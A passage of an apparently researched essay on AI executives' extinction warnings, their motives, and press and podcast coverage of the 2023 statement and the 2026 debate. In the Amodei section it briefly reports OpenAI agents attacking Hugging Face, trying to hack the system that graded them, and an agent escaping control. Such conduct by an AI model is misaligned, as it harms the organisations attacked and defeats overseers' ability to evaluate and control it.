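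Two years later, in May 2025, Altman took a different position, telling another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a company could release a model would be "disastrous". By then Donald Trump was back in office and favored light regulation, and OpenAI was planning data centers worth up to $500 billion, a project Altman had announced at the White House. In an essay that June, Altman wrote that superintelligence was close and "much less weird than it seems like it should be".

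Altman did not stop talking about the danger altogether. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks* covers a later appeal by the company for more research on controlling superintelligent systems. But in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, he described the bad outcome as a handful of companies holding all the power. TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct* found its language much softer than in his 2025 essay, mainly about how soon superintelligence would arrive. In early September 2026, days before Coxon resigned, Altman complained that the industry had done "a terrible job" of explaining AI's benefits, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*.

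### Amodei's figures and Hassabis's caution

Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, while he was at Google. *Concrete Problems* is about accidents, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase, and says that discussing extreme scenarios could make the debate needlessly speculative. He then joined OpenAI, left in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic the next year. In Senate testimony in July 2023, he focused on the possibility that AI would help people make biological weapons within two or three years.

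That autumn he said on a podcast that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" might be 10 to 25 percent. In September 2025 he said at an Axios event that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". People often quote these figures as his odds of extinction, but the first explicitly included misuse by people and governments, and neither was limited to everyone dying.

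In October 2024 Amodei published a long essay on how AI might cure diseases and end poverty. In January 2026 he published a companion essay on the risks, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his warnings of casualties "in the millions or more" and his admission that AI companies are themselves a danger, which he found "somewhat awkward" to say as the head of one. But in the same essay he criticized what he called doomerism, a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. He thought some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 had sounded like preachers or science fiction writers and provoked a backlash. He also called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable".

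Hassabis has said the least. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with him in 2010, told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". When Google bought the company in 2014, the founders obtained a promise of an ethics board. Hassabis told the *Guardian* in October 2023 that the world should take AI's risks as seriously as climate change. On a podcast in 2025, he declined to give odds of catastrophe because a figure would imply too much precision, but said the risk was "definitely non-zero". By then he was running Google's combined AI research and competing with ChatGPT. In February 2025 he co-wrote the post announcing that Google was dropping its pledge not to build AI for weapons. The post cited global competition.

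### The appeals of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their employers believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun "our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Since no company or country wants to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

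The statement doesn't mention extinction, though some signers came close to doing so in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate". Amodei signed the statement, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. The statement's website doesn't list Altman or Hassabis among its most prominent signers, although one Google researcher said Hassabis had supported having the ability to slow down.

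Amodei went further on September 12, four days after Coxon's resignation. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind since January. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which shook him because OpenAI's agents had sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which would still be far short of human extinction.

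His plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to accept at once. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach terms with authoritarian states. He still thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the weak models of the time would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology.

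The next day Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." paddo compared the two men's writing and found that they agreed only about the danger. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and he left Anthropic to set its own pace until others joined it.

Other executives backed Anthropic's CEO within hours. Murphy's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (2026) counted three chief executives who wanted a slowdown. paddo counted four and called it a coordinated launch. The Washington Free Beacon's hostile editorial *Hey Dario* (2026) also included Google's AI company. According to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman warned of losing control of powerful systems and of a few organizations controlling them.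 He supported independent auditors and shared standards, but he too said pacing did not mean stopping.

On November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued that the wish to keep people in control was a reason both to build AI and to restrain it. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested perplexity as the measure. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Pachocki had proposed the same measure a week earlier. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so a better model has a lower score. A model that typically gives the actual next word a one in ten chance has a perplexity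 of 10.

The two men wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. But in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) noted that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

### Did they believe it?

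The simplest explanation for the warnings is that the leaders believe them. On this account, they are building advanced AI even though they think it could kill everyone, because they expect somebody to build it regardless and think the world is safer if a careful company gets there first.

Evidence that the leaders believed their warnings would include statements made before they had anything to sell, and private statements that match their public ones. Altman's 2015 post is good evidence of the first kind, and Legg's interview is similar evidence about DeepMind's founders. A 2016 *New Yorker* profile reported that Altman kept guns, gold and gas masks in case of disasters, including an attack by AI. His email to Musk is weaker evidence than it seems. Musk had been warning about AI in public since 2014 and was rich enough to fund a laboratory, so anyone hoping for his money had a reason to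 sound worried. In his lawsuit, Musk accused Altman of preying on this fear.

The best evidence about executives' motives comes from Coxon and the colleagues who confirmed his account. If executives are more afraid in private than they sound in the press, they probably didn't invent the fear for publicity, because someone doing that would be expected to exaggerate it in public.

Their behavior is harder to interpret. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped, and said this came "at a real competitive cost". But Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause unilaterally that February. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because he was not worried enough to delay selling shares. Still, someone convinced that rivals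 will go ahead anyway may see no point in stopping alone.

That conviction is the weakest part of the argument for building. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 20 percent chance of extinction if a reckless rival builds superintelligence, and 15 percent if his own company does it. Joining the race looks like a duty. But another competitor also makes everyone hurry. If his entry raises the danger from a rival's victory to 25 percent, and he has an even chance of winning, the overall risk is

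(0.5 × 15) + (0.5 × 25) = 20 percent,

and he has achieved nothing except a valuable company. He can be quite sincere about the danger and still be too easily persuaded that he should be the one to build it.

### Does danger sell the product?

Critics have long suspected that extinction warnings are advertising. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) makes the case well because its argument doesn't depend on anyone lying. AI companies need enormous sums before they have shown they can earn them back. Investors will pay only for an extraordinarily powerful technology, and a machine that might end the human race sounds like one. "If AI can wipe out civilization," Serazio writes, "it can surely handle some work emails." The warnings would therefore help sell AI, "intentional or not".

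Admitting that a product is dangerous may convince buyers of its power more than boasting would, because the maker seems to be speaking against his own interest. OpenAI saw early on that such warnings could attract attention. In February 2019, when Amodei worked there, the company withheld the full version of a text generator called GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and newspapers around the world wrote about a model that few people would otherwise have heard of.

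The step from danger to usefulness is weaker, because something can be powerful and still be of no use to most offices, like a nerve agent. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and the empowerment of entrepreneurs. Anthropic's 2023 pitch to investors, which TechCrunch obtained, made claims of great power that didn't depend on extinction. It said the company's models could "automate large portions of the economy" and that the leading companies would soon be too far ahead to catch.

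Market reactions are inconclusive. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, notes that AI shares fell during the September warnings. That seems to count against the theory, but investors may have been reacting to the prospect of a slowdown. The warnings evidently hadn't scared buyers away by the time Anthropic held its record share offering two months later, but Karpf mentions two consecutive profitable quarters, which would attract investors even to a company that never talked about danger.

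Warning about AI can also hurt the company that does it. According to Stanciuc, the White House invoked national security powers in June 2026 to force two of Anthropic's models offline worldwide. Nobody has shown that Amodei's warnings caused this, but a company that keeps telling governments its technology is dangerous should expect that one might believe it. His warnings have also made him political enemies. The Washington Free Beacon, for example, told him to "shut up and dribble", an insult usually aimed at athletes who voice opinions. An injured person's lawyer could also quote an executive's warnings to show that the company had foreseen the harm.

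Another reply is that many people who give the same warning have nothing to sell. Hinton had retired, Yudkowsky wants the industry closed, and Coxon told Mills that he had left Anthropic before any of his shares vested. This rules out the idea that companies invented the extinction claim as a marketing trick, but it doesn't explain why their leaders repeat it.

A modified version of the theory fits Anthropic better, which is that a company may profit by persuading people that AI in general is dangerous and that its own AI is the careful kind. Amodei came close to saying this when he told TIME that Anthropic had tried to turn its commitment to safety into an advantage instead of a handicap. Quartz described his January essay as partly "a positioning statement". Microsoft also presented its AI as the careful kind when it announced that it would pursue "humanist superintelligence". An internal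 memo recommending talk of extinction because it attracted customers would be much stronger evidence, but the best-known emails from Musk's lawsuit contain nothing like that.

### Rules that hurt someone else

Altman and Amodei have both asked for regulation, so people may suspect that they wanted to burden competitors. Established companies can afford lawyers, audits and safety teams more easily than new ones. If fear of extinction leads to strict rules, and established companies help write them, those companies may face less competition. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

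We can test this accusation by comparing what the leaders said in public with what their companies lobbied for. OpenAI's record doesn't quite match it, because the company seems to have preferred strict rules for future systems and light ones for existing systems. AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI 'Superintelligence' is Like Nuclear Power* reports that in a 2023 post, Altman and his colleagues wanted to exempt systems below superintelligence from licenses and audits. This would have helped small rivals, but it would also have exempted everything OpenAI was selling. *TIME* later published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union in 2022 against treating general-purpose systems like its own as inherently high-risk. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required the largest developers to take precautions against catastrophes.

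Anthropic asked for amendments to the same bill and then said that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. In 2025 it endorsed a milder California law, SB 53, whose heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic is one of them, so the law would do little to help it crush start-ups. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Amodei, unlike the rest of the industry, wanted the government to vet the most advanced systems before release, at a time when the Trump administration was resisting regulation.

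Karpf objects that Amodei tends to ask for what Anthropic already does. If the law required every AI company to copy Anthropic's testing, only its competitors would have to change. He also doubts that the embedded evaluators would be independent without government power behind them. If Anthropic's funders paid them well, they would depend on the company. If they earned a fifth of what the engineers beside them earned, they would soon be applying for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron.

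Amodei's own essay also gives some support to the suspicion. He writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf thought Anthropic was winning the race that September, and if every company slows down together, the leader stays in front. But a sincere company leader would propose the same thing, because other companies would not agree to a plan that ruined them, and his own investors would not accept one that ruined Anthropic. Support for a rule that hurt Anthropic more than its rivals would distinguish between the two explanations.

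Lennard suggests that the warnings protect the whole industry by distracting people. She points out that they came while Americans were turning against data centers and schools were banning AI from classrooms, and says that talk of the end of the world is a convenient way to avoid discussing either. However, Amodei also discusses present harms, including cyberattacks and lost jobs, and confirming her argument would require evidence that attention to data centers fell when the warnings came. Lennard could be right whether or not the executives believe their warnings, and OpenAI's lobbying supports her argument somewhat.

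### Recruits and later excuses

Many talented AI researchers are afraid of what they are building, and an employer who shares that fear may find it easier to hire them. Coxon and Leike both went from OpenAI to Anthropic, and the reporter Amrith Ramkumar told PBS that Anthropic's reputation for safety drew Coxon there. This shows that the reputation attracts people, but not that Amodei speaks about danger in order to attract them.

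Better evidence would resemble a 2016 email to Musk, which OpenAI released during their dispute. In it, Sutskever wrote that sharing all of OpenAI's research was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", although the company would become less open later. OpenAI's founders were therefore capable of choosing a public principle partly for its effect on hiring. No similar email about extinction has been part of the public argument. A company that recruits people by telling them the world is in danger also risks having them take the danger seriously, as Coxon did.

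Executives might also have issued the warnings to protect themselves from blame. After a disaster, an executive who had warned everyone could say that he had hidden nothing and that governments had failed to act. Investors who had been told about a risk would also find it harder to claim that the company had deceived them. This would explain cautious language in a prospectus, but not why Amodei told CBS News that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks, which most defense lawyers would probably have advised against saying. This explanation has the least support. Lawyers' advice or drafts of the warnings could show that legal protection was the purpose, but no such advice is public.

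### How far the label fits each leader

Amodei fits the definition of an availability entrepreneur best, at least in 2026. He published a three-step agenda while Coxon's post was still in the news and gave television interviews the next day. He also uses memorable images. Quartz counted twelve uses of the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in his January essay, and in a later essay on policy, he compared slow governments to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. But he is mostly vivid about the power of AI and the loss of control over it. Others, including his own employees, have been much more explicit about everyone dying.

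Altman's case is less clear. His 2015 posts resemble an early campaign: they made an alarming claim and demanded regulation, and a new organization followed within months. For much of the time since, he has tried to make AI's benefits easier to imagine, which would make him an availability entrepreneur for the other side. In September 2026 he argued for shared standards at the UN Security Council, and in November he and Brockman published a proposal that gave him a safety agenda again, but he appealed to the fear of losing control rather than extinction.

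Hassabis mainly passed the claim along and did not campaign for it. His signature gave the one-sentence statement authority, and his remarks since then have kept the danger a respectable subject, but he has usually discussed it only when asked and then returned to talking about science. Evidence of a plan to draw attention to extinction, or a draft showing that he chose his words for their effect, would change this assessment.

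## How did journalists change the message?

Journalists often made the extinction claim sound more certain than the people who made it did, especially in headlines. But most articles about AI never mentioned it. In a sample of news from 27 countries between 2022 and 2024, about 7 percent of the articles that described harm from AI mentioned an existential risk. Newsrooms' choices are easiest to compare on May 30, 2023, when many outlets reported the same 22-word sentence from the Center for AI Safety.

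### Why the sentence was easy to report

The statement contained no new evidence about AI. The news was who had signed it, so reporters opened with "experts" and "industry leaders". Editors like stories that are new, alarming and about well-known people, and this one was also unusual because executives were warning about their own industry. Reporters usually can't announce that a product might kill everyone without citing an authority, and here they could cite the signatories.

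The statement was also easy to cover. The Center for AI Safety sent it out with a list of notable signers and their distinctions, a quotation from J. Robert Oppenheimer about the atomic bomb, and a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future. Most of the reports discussed below quote the one-sentence statement in full, which no newspaper would have done with the longer pause letter.

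At least one newspaper, the *New York Times*, had the statement before the public did. Slashdot's *AI Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* preserves a first version of Roose's article, in which the leaders were still "planning to warn on Tuesday" and the center was "expected" to release the statement. Early access like this, or like Coxon's exclusive for the *Wall Street Journal*, gives a careful reporter time to interview people and gives the source some say over who tells the story first. Everyone else had to hurry, and CNN published its report, by Fung (2023), at 9:33 a.m. Eastern. A New York television station had the Associated Press version on its website ten minutes later.

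AI coverage has also involved few people. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) cites a study of 3,098 articles from four American and British outlets over 11 years. Cade Metz, who later broke the story of Hinton's departure from Google, wrote more than 200 of them. The paper also cites a study in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70 percent of the media space in both countries over 30 years. When a few reporters rely on a few experts, a statement with Hinton's name at the top is more likely to get coverage.

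### From the statement to the evening news

*After amplification* (2003), a chapter on risk communication, calls the mass media's role as an amplification station a "core, unresolved question". Comparing how different newsrooms handled the same sentence gives a partial answer.

The sentence ranked preventing extinction by AI alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. It gave no probability or date and didn't specify which AI systems the signers had in mind, but the center's press release attributed the risk to "advanced, future AI systems".

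That condition was missing from the first wire story, the Associated Press's *Artificial intelligence threatens extinction, experts say in new warning* (2023). The agency quoted the sentence accurately in the second paragraph. But the only AI product it named was ChatGPT, once to identify Sam Altman's company and once as an example of the chatbots that had intensified people's worries. A reader could easily have concluded that ChatGPT itself was the threat.

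The agency's reporters later expanded the story, and the fuller version is much better. In the copy published by the Utah broadcaster KSL, *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts say in new warning*, Dan Hendrycks explains that "nobody is saying that GPT-4 or ChatGPT today" causes these concerns. He compares the signers to nuclear scientists in the 1930s who urged caution before anyone had built a bomb. Unfortunately, this explanation comes in the thirteenth paragraph. Editors who are short of space traditionally cut wire stories from the bottom, so it would be among the first things removed.

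The headline had changed as well, from "threatens extinction" to "raises risk of extinction". Two outlets used the first wording for the short story, so it probably came from the Associated Press, which seems to have softened it during the day. The *Columbian*, a newspaper in Washington state, improved on the agency's work when it ran O’Brien's *Experts* (2023), a copy of the longer story. It added a subheading saying that the letter called for the threat to be a priority, which few other headlines mentioned.

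The next day, ABC News' 52-second video *AI experts warn of human extinction* (2023) summarized the signers' concern as a fear that AI could wipe out humanity "if it gets into the wrong hands". ABC had dropped the statement's condition about future systems and added one that wasn't in the statement, which makes the danger a matter of terrorists or hostile governments. Many signers feared that nobody would be able to control AI. ABC's own website had quoted the sentence in full the day before, in Zahn (2023), *AI leaders warn the technology poses 'risk of extinction'*. Even a short report had time to quote it, as Democracy Now!'s *Tech Experts Warn Against “Risk of Extinction from AI”* (2023) did after a one-sentence introduction.

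### Stronger, sooner and with a robot

Other outlets made the danger sound more certain. Roose wrote that AI "might one day" pose an existential threat, which accurately reflected the signers' disagreement about how likely the threat was and when it might come. AppleInsider's *AI could lead humanity to extinction if not controlled, claims experts* said that AI "will be as dangerous as pandemics and nuclear war". Business Post's *AI experts warn it risks extinction of humanity* said that AI was already as dangerous as nuclear war. Both outlets turned a call to prioritize AI risk alongside other risks into a claim that AI was equally dangerous, as the center's own press release had done in its headline.

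In Britain, the *Daily Mail* printed Allen's *A.I. 'could wipe out humanity'* with a second line that called the threat "as bad as nuclear war". Neither quoted phrase is in the statement. British headline writers often use quotation marks to show that a claim is someone else's, but a reader who doesn't know the convention will take the phrases for the signers' words. In *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, Vincent kept the claim but changed its tone, telling Australians that the world's biggest creators of AI were "screaming in unison" when they had signed a web form.

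*Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI*, published by WHYY, a public radio station in Philadelphia, opens by saying the experts warned that AI models "could soon be smarter and more powerful than us" and that it was time to impose limits. Some signers thought both things, but the article attributed this timescale and policy to the whole group, which had never agreed on them.

AppleInsider also added a picture of HAL 9000, the computer that kills its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, with a caption that misquotes the film. *AI leaders publish desultory public statement addressing 'risk of extinction'* (Bicheno, 2023) ran under a still from *The Terminator*, although the article itself was dismissive. The same sort of image can therefore make a warning vivid or make it look silly. It also misrepresents the argument by suggesting that AI must be self-aware to be dangerous. David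 Krueger, who initiated the statement, told the Associated Press that this isn't so, and that researchers had hesitated to speak out because they didn't want to seem to be suggesting "AI doing something magic".

Not every change made the warning stronger. Fung and the BBC both wrote that "dozens" of people had signed, when more than 350 had. All of these examples come from a single news day, so they don't show how often each kind of change occurs.

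### The expert on the other side

BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* quotes the statement and immediately follows it with "But others say the fears are overblown." Fair-minded journalists often pair a warning with a denial, which also protects their news organization from the charge of taking sides. But readers learn only that there are two camps, not how large they are or how many people stand in between. The format leaves out people who, like the typical machine learning researcher in the 2022 survey, put the chance of disaster at 5 percent and believe neither "AI will kill us" nor "this is nonsense."

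The opposing expert may also be answering a different question. The critics in the longer Associated Press story complained that warnings from AI companies exaggerated what their products could do and distracted from regulating existing problems. Both complaints could be right even if AI might kill everyone. Readers may still have taken them as a rebuttal, and the pairing would then have weakened the extinction claim even though nobody had argued against it. Kasperson and colleagues thought public disputes between experts could instead leave people more worried, and nobody measured which effect this coverage had.

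Some journalists treated the statement mainly as publicity. In *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI?*, Sullivan reported critics' doubts that the signers were acting in good faith. Bicheno thought the rush to signal concern looked "increasingly disingenuous" when the same companies were racing ahead with AI. Such doubts are reasonable about Altman, but they make less sense about Hinton, who had just left Google, or the scholars of pandemics and climate who also signed.

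A third response is to change the subject. In September 2026, Lennard objected to a debate in which AI brings either apocalypse or redemption, because it leaves no room to discuss data centers or AI in warfare. Sometimes people stopped talking about the claim altogether. This had happened by March 2026, six months before Coxon resigned, when the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy published a podcast page on the change. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* recalls that extinction had once seemed to be all anyone in AI wanted to discuss, but then "we moved on" and people were using AI to plan birthday parties.

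### What researchers found when they counted

Measuring how common a changed claim is requires counting articles, not just citing examples. Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including Fox News, the BBC and the *Times of India*. The articles were published in the six months before and after the launch of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The average number of articles rose from 132 a month before the launch to 842 a month after it.

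The researchers used software to identify the "semantic frames" in 49,120 sentences. A frame is the type of situation a sentence describes and the roles in it. A Warning frame, for instance, has a speaker and a topic. After the launch, the share of Warning frames tripled, and the share of articles with at least one danger-related frame rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. Frames for quoting people and for leaders also became more common, which fits a story increasingly told through experts and executives.

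Ryazanov and colleagues illustrate the Warning frame with a sentence about artists who object to AI-generated images, so the frame's growth does not mean that warnings about extinction tripled.

Two people then read 400 of the sentences about danger, half from each period. One found that AI was the source of the danger in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones, while the other got 31 and 67.5 percent. Much of the increase came from specific abuses such as fraud, but broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, from 13 to 28 percent by one count and from 16 to 30.5 percent by the other. Journalists were writing more often about "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without saying what these were. In Moussaïd and colleagues' chains of conversations about triclosan, the details similarly disappeared faster than the alarm.

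ChatGPT may not explain the whole increase in warnings. The second six months also include the pause letter, Yudkowsky's *TIME* article and Hinton's departure, so campaigners may have caused some of the increase. Ryazanov and colleagues compare the two halves and don't claim to have found the cause. Their collection stops on May 31, 2023, a day after the one-sentence statement, and it leaves out the *New York Times* and other newspapers that charge for access.

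*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is the study that comes closest to counting the extinction claim itself. The researchers gathered 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find and summarize the harms described in them. GPT-4o found harms in 16,312 articles. Of these, 50.6 percent covered harms to society, such as lost jobs and political deception, 32.9 percent covered legal matters and rights, 7.24 percent covered existential risks, and 1.86 percent covered the environment.

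That works out at about 1,180 articles, or less than 3% of those the researchers collected. An article counted whether extinction was in its headline or mentioned once near the end. The classification was rough, since GPT-4o put 155 of 1,060 test items into plainly wrong categories. But the true figure would have to be several times higher for extinction to be a leading theme of AI news in those years. Allaham and colleagues conclude that journalists cared more about harms that were already happening than about what public figures said about superintelligence.

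Opinion pages in Swedish newspapers followed a similar pattern. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 opinion pieces that were really about AI. Long-term risk was central to 11 of them, short-term risk to 31, and the other 32 did not make risk a main argument. No politician, nonprofit representative or academic computer scientist wrote about long-term risk. One mathematician wrote four of the 11 pieces that focused on it.

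### By country and by politics

Allaham and colleagues found existential risks in 9 percent of European articles, about the same share of Middle Eastern articles, and 6.7 percent of North American ones. Africa had the lowest share. These gaps are small. The sample has no Latin American outlets, and it includes only articles in English, so it is weak evidence of what most Europeans read.

National interests may also affect coverage. According to a study cited by Bruinsma and colleagues, mainstream Canadian outlets have been reluctant to cover controversies about AI because the country sees the industry as a national project and its journalists defer to technical experts. If that is right, Canadian outlets weakened warnings of every kind, even though Hinton and Bengio both work in Canada.

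The evidence for differences by political leaning is weaker. Using ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check, Allaham and colleagues found existential risks in 9.1 percent of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8 percent from left-leaning ones. In Oceania, the share for right-leaning outlets was 23.1 percent. But the region's sample includes very few articles from these outlets, possibly only 13, since the two percentages published for them, 23.1 and 61.5, match 3 and 8 articles out of 13.

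*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same researchers, looks more closely at the United States, which supplied 7,893 of its 12,385 articles from six countries. When right-leaning American outlets wrote about the safety of AI systems, they tended to describe machines that might annihilate humankind or take control of civilization. Left-leaning outlets wrote about unreliable products, such as a ChatGPT whose "crude guardrails" anyone could break. This contrast comes from examples, not from a count of how often each appeared. Right-leaning outlets wrote most about deliberate misuse of AI, not extinction. Their coverage of misuse, which came up in 43.1 percent of their articles, included fears that the government would use AI to "push a leftist agenda".

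The two studies by Allaham and colleagues cover the same months and use the same news database, so they probably share many articles and shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other. Only the 27-country study has a category devoted to existential risk, and even that one includes disasters that people could survive:

| Study | Category nearest to extinction | What else it includes |
|---|---|---|
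| Ryazanov and colleagues | Broad or unspecified threats | Any danger the writer left vague |
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | Existential risks | Loss of control that leads to war or cyber conflict |
| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | AI system safety, failures and limitations | Ordinary malfunctions and weak safeguards |
| Bruinsma and colleagues | Long-term risk | Any hypothetical future harm |

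Figures for "risk" in general can be badly misleading about coverage of extinction. Bruinsma and colleagues cite a study of news from 2010 to 2022 in which 47 percent of AI-focused articles explicitly addressed risks. It counted cybercrime and cyberwar, false information, surveillance and biased data as risks, but not extinction. All of these collections also end by October 2024, before the 2025 book and the much heavier coverage of September 2026.

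### Did reporters just pass it on?

After Coxon's resignation, several writers accused the press of repeating the industry's talk of doom without checking it. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, thought tech companies had persuaded reporters to "hyperventilate". By his account, the press had spent weeks telling the public that software had reached human-level awareness and was about to kill everybody. That is unfair to the better reporting. The *Wall Street Journal*, for example, quoted Coxon's forecast that things "could be" out of control by the end of the following year. Bode has a stronger case against headlines. He didn't think AI was harmless, and he wanted reporters to cover the "potentially fatal outcomes at scale" of which he saw "no shortage" in its rushed adoption.

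The science writer Philip Ball objected to the choice of sources. Ball (2026) argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that people who work in AI have mostly been wrong in their predictions and that their jobs make them less reliable commentators. This is a useful warning to reporters who treat an employee's predictions as authoritative. But an employee is an excellent source on what colleagues believe, which was most of what Coxon claimed to know. Ball goes too far in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* when he presents extinction as a story imposed by the AI industry, because Yudkowsky was telling it before OpenAI existed.

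Torres (2026), in *The Media Is Failing Us*, makes a different complaint, that journalists don't explain their sources' intellectual background. Émile Torres places Coxon, Nate Soares and Daniel Kokotajlo in what Torres calls the TESCREAL movement, named for seven overlapping philosophies that include transhumanism and effective altruism. Torres belonged to it for ten years and holds it partly responsible for starting the race to build superintelligence. People can reasonably dispute whether this is one movement and who belongs to it. But readers would understand the warnings better if they knew that some of the people who fear superintelligence and some of those building it share an intellectual history. Torres names Kelsey Piper, Shakeel Hashim and Ezra Klein among the few journalists who know about it.

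Reporters have addressed the charge of hype. On PBS, Amrith Ramkumar described the theory that Anthropic's "doom-and-gloom claims" are marketing, then pointed out that Coxon had left the company and that AI models really had hacked other organizations. That month, WNYC's program about the press, On the Media, devoted an episode to the subject, *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*. Linehan (2026) conceded in the *Irish Times* article *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* that the coverage left people "uncomfortably short on answers".

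Some of that shortage is unavoidable. A reporter can confirm that a model broke into a company's computers, or that a researcher left before his shares vested, but nobody can confirm a 10 percent chance of extinction. A reporter can still tell readers which systems the warning is about, how likely and how soon the speaker thinks the disaster is, and what the critics dispute. The longer Associated Press story of May 2023 did a fair amount of this. The short one gave only the names of signatories, the one-sentence statement and a mention of ChatGPT.

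## What did podcasts, videos and social platforms add?

Podcasts gave people who believe the extinction claim hours to explain it, while a newspaper would have quoted a few sentences. Guests used the time to give reasons, state conditions and admit doubts. But most people who hear about a long interview never listen to all of it, and the titles, descriptions and clips they see often leave out the conditions. On social platforms, ranking software determines which clips and posts people see. Researchers have found that such software can favor angry posts, but the best-known studies did not test posts about AI.

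### Three hours with a trusted host

A podcast host publishes nearly the whole conversation, often with a single guest, while a newspaper reporter chooses a few sentences from an interview and usually adds a critic. Regular listeners may have heard the host every week for years and feel they know him. In 1956, Donald Horton and Richard Wohl called such one-sided friendships with broadcasters "para-social". In Kasperson and colleagues' terms, a popular host is both a news outlet and an opinion leader, so a guest he takes seriously gains some of his credibility.

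Yudkowsky reached several such audiences in early 2023. On February 20, five weeks before the pause letter, the cryptocurrency show Bankless published an interview with him under the title "We're All Gonna Die". It opened with an extract in which he said that the fabric of reality was starting to fray, but also that "this thing alone cannot end the world", apparently meaning the latest chatbot. The hosts' teaser thus included a qualification that their title lacked. A podcast index that lists the episode as *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023) mentions "diverse expert engagement to mitigate potential catastrophic outcomes", as though he had called for experts to confer. People also posted two transcripts of the interview with important errors, which someone later corrected.

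The Lex Fridman Podcast followed at the end of March with the episode "Eliezer Yudkowsky: Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization". It ran for more than three hours, which gave Yudkowsky time to explain why he expected civilization to end. He argued that scientists normally make mistakes, learn from them and try again, but that the first time people fail to control something much smarter than they are, they die. To show what "much smarter" means, he asked Fridman to imagine being shut in a box connected to the internet of aliens who think far more slowly than Fridman does. Fridman suggested that opening up GPT-4 would let more people study its safety, but Yudkowsky strongly disagreed.

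Yudkowsky was nearly certain, so the extra time on podcasts didn't make him sound less sure. But it let listeners who doubted his conclusion find the step they rejected, such as the assumption that nobody would learn anything useful from failures with weaker systems.

Dwarkesh Patel, whose Dwarkesh Podcast is popular with AI researchers, spent four hours that spring giving Yudkowsky reasons why AI might not kill everyone. In his description of the episode, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Patel wrote that his guest had "explained why I was wrong". He also pointed listeners to the 69 minutes in which they debated "the main reasons I still think doom is unlikely".

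### What Kokotajlo told Rogan

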